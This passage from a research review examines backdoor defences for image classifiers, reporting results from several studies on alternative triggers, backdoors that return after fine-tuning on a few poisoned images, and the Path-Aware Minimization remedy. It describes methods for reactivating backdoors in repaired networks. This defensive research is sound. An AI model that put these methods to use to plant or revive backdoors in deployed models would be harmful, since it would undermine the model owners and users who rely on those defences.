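| WaNet | 128 | 0.72 / −0.18 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
| Bpp | 1,327 | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.12 |
| BadNets | 243 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.00 |

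For WaNet and Bpp, the images that moved to the target class had already shifted strongly along the trigger's direction by layer 7, which is good evidence that the small changes activated the backdoor without the trigger. For the patch triggers, BadNets and TrojanNN, the two groups barely differed at layer 7. A clear difference appeared only near the output, where moving towards the target class is enough to explain it. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that changes this small can imitate a faint trigger but not a visible patch.

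The pattern varied between datasets. On TinyImageNet, SSBA, another faint trigger, behaved like WaNet and Bpp, and 2,224 of the 3,200 images moved to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the link was weaker for WaNet. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.21 for images that moved to the target class and −0.17 for the rest, and both groups varied widely.

These results support the idea of a backdoor region for faint triggers, but not for patches. Abad and colleagues' search may still have used the backdoor in their BadNets models, because it aimed for the target class and could make larger changes. The networks also differ. When Abad and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on their ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, the target class was among the least common wrong answers, at only 1% for WaNet. In the vision transformer for CIFAR-10 and WaNet, it was the answer for 38% of the images. How close the region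 lies to ordinary images may therefore depend on the network.

Karayalçin and colleagues also started from triggered images and searched for changes that would make the network stop predicting the target class. On CIFAR-100, roughly 20% to 50% of the images returned to their true class. In the later layers, these images' activations moved strongly against the trigger's direction for every attack. The activations of images that moved to some other class did too, so part of the movement may reflect leaving the target class.

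### Backdoors that return after brief training

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired networks relearn the backdoor unusually fast. They trained each network for five more passes on a small set of images, nearly all of them clean. For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the attack. An owner could accidentally do something similar by fine-tuning a repaired model on new data that contained a few poisoned images.

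They gave the same extra training to networks that had never had a backdoor and to networks repaired by unlearning with the real trigger, which they call exact purification. The table gives the percentage attack success rate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after this training. LC is a clean-label attack.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
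| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

Of the five defences tested, ANP removes neurons, FST resets the network's final layer and then fine-tunes the network, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and unlearns the reconstruction. All five reduced the attack success rate to under 6%, but training on a few poisoned images restored most of the backdoor. Networks that had never been backdoored learned almost nothing from the same images, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made the backdoor easier to relearn.

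This control makes the evidence much stronger than that from Abad and colleagues' search, but the number of poisoned images has to be chosen carefully. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets because ten would also have taught the backdoor to a clean network. The backdoor didn't always return. With the blended trigger, a 1% poisoning rate and ANP as the defence, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

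Exact purification is nearly the same procedure as the unlearning that Abad and colleagues tested, but the two studies reach opposite conclusions about it. Unlearning may remove the backdoor, in which case the alternative triggers found afterwards are ordinary adversarial images. Or the network may have learned to ignore the original trigger, which would make that trigger hard to relearn, while other patterns can still activate the backdoor. Min and colleagues used the original trigger in their extra training, so their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

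They also tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the repaired network. They trained a second network to make a small change to each image so that the repaired network would produce the same outputs as its retrained version. With these changes, the attack success rate on triggered images rose by 66 percentage points on average, while the repaired network rarely assigned clean images to the target class. The changes had little effect on a network without a backdoor.

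That last result is partly by design. In a first version, the changes also fooled clean networks, so the researchers added a penalty for changes that worked on the exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one. The result still shows that the repaired networks have weaknesses that clean networks don't share. Changes made for one defence had an average success rate of 32% on networks repaired with another.

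### Moving further from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain the rapid return by how close a repaired network remains to the backdoored one. If $W_0$ are the backdoored weights and $W_1$ the repaired ones, they tested the mixtures

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1. With the five ordinary defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored network's share exceeded about 80%.

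Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to create a similar safety margin without the real trigger. It uses BTI to reconstruct the trigger, then trains on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, all with their true labels. At each step, it calculates the loss for weights that lie a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored network:

$$\min_W\; L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}\right)$$

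As a simplified example, suppose a single weight controls the backdoor. It starts at 5, and the trigger works whenever the weight is above 2. Ordinary fine-tuning might stop at 1.9, and a later increase of 0.5 would bring the backdoor back. With $\rho = 1$, PAM calculates the loss as if the weight were 1 higher, so training continues until the weight is below 1. The same increase then leaves it below 1.5, so the trigger still doesn't work.

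For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PAM reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 2.2%, and the rate rose only to 4.6% after the extra training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The results were worse on TinyImageNet, where the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 7.5% and clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%.

A higher $\rho$ makes the backdoor less likely to return but lowers clean accuracy. For the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, $\rho = 0.1$ left clean accuracy at 94.0%, but the attack success rate rose back to 33.3% after the extra training. With $\rho = 0.9$, clean accuracy was 92.0% and the attack success rate after the extra training was only 0.3%. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which an owner who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set minimum.

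Stepping towards the backdoored weights seems important. When the researchers combined BTI with a method that makes the network robust to small weight changes in general, the attack success rate returned to at least 92% for all four attacks.

### Projection and orthogonalization

These experiments on repaired networks all used fine-tuning or pruning, and a projection edit might behave differently. The edit removes any shift along the trigger's direction, whichever pattern caused it, so it should block alternative triggers that work only by moving activations along that direction. These include the small changes that activated the WaNet and Bpp backdoors in vision transformers. Abad and colleagues also conclude that defences should target the backdoor's direction in activation space and not just its trigger. But an attacker could still search for a pattern that reaches the target class along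 another direction. If large pixel changes are allowed, the search would probably succeed as often as on a clean network.

Orthogonalization may be less durable if someone trains the network further. It stops the layers from writing along the trigger's direction but doesn't change the weights that read from the residual stream. If later layers still respond to that direction, a small update that lets an earlier layer write along it again could restore the backdoor. Further training on clean images restored the backdoor in the VGG16 network that Hsieh and colleagues edited. A projection kept as a separate step would block this route, unless the training moved the backdoor to a new direction.

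Karayalçin and colleagues tested their orthogonalized models only with the original triggers. A follow-up experiment could test both predictions by repeating the search for alternative triggers and the brief retraining on those models, with models that never had a backdoor as a control.
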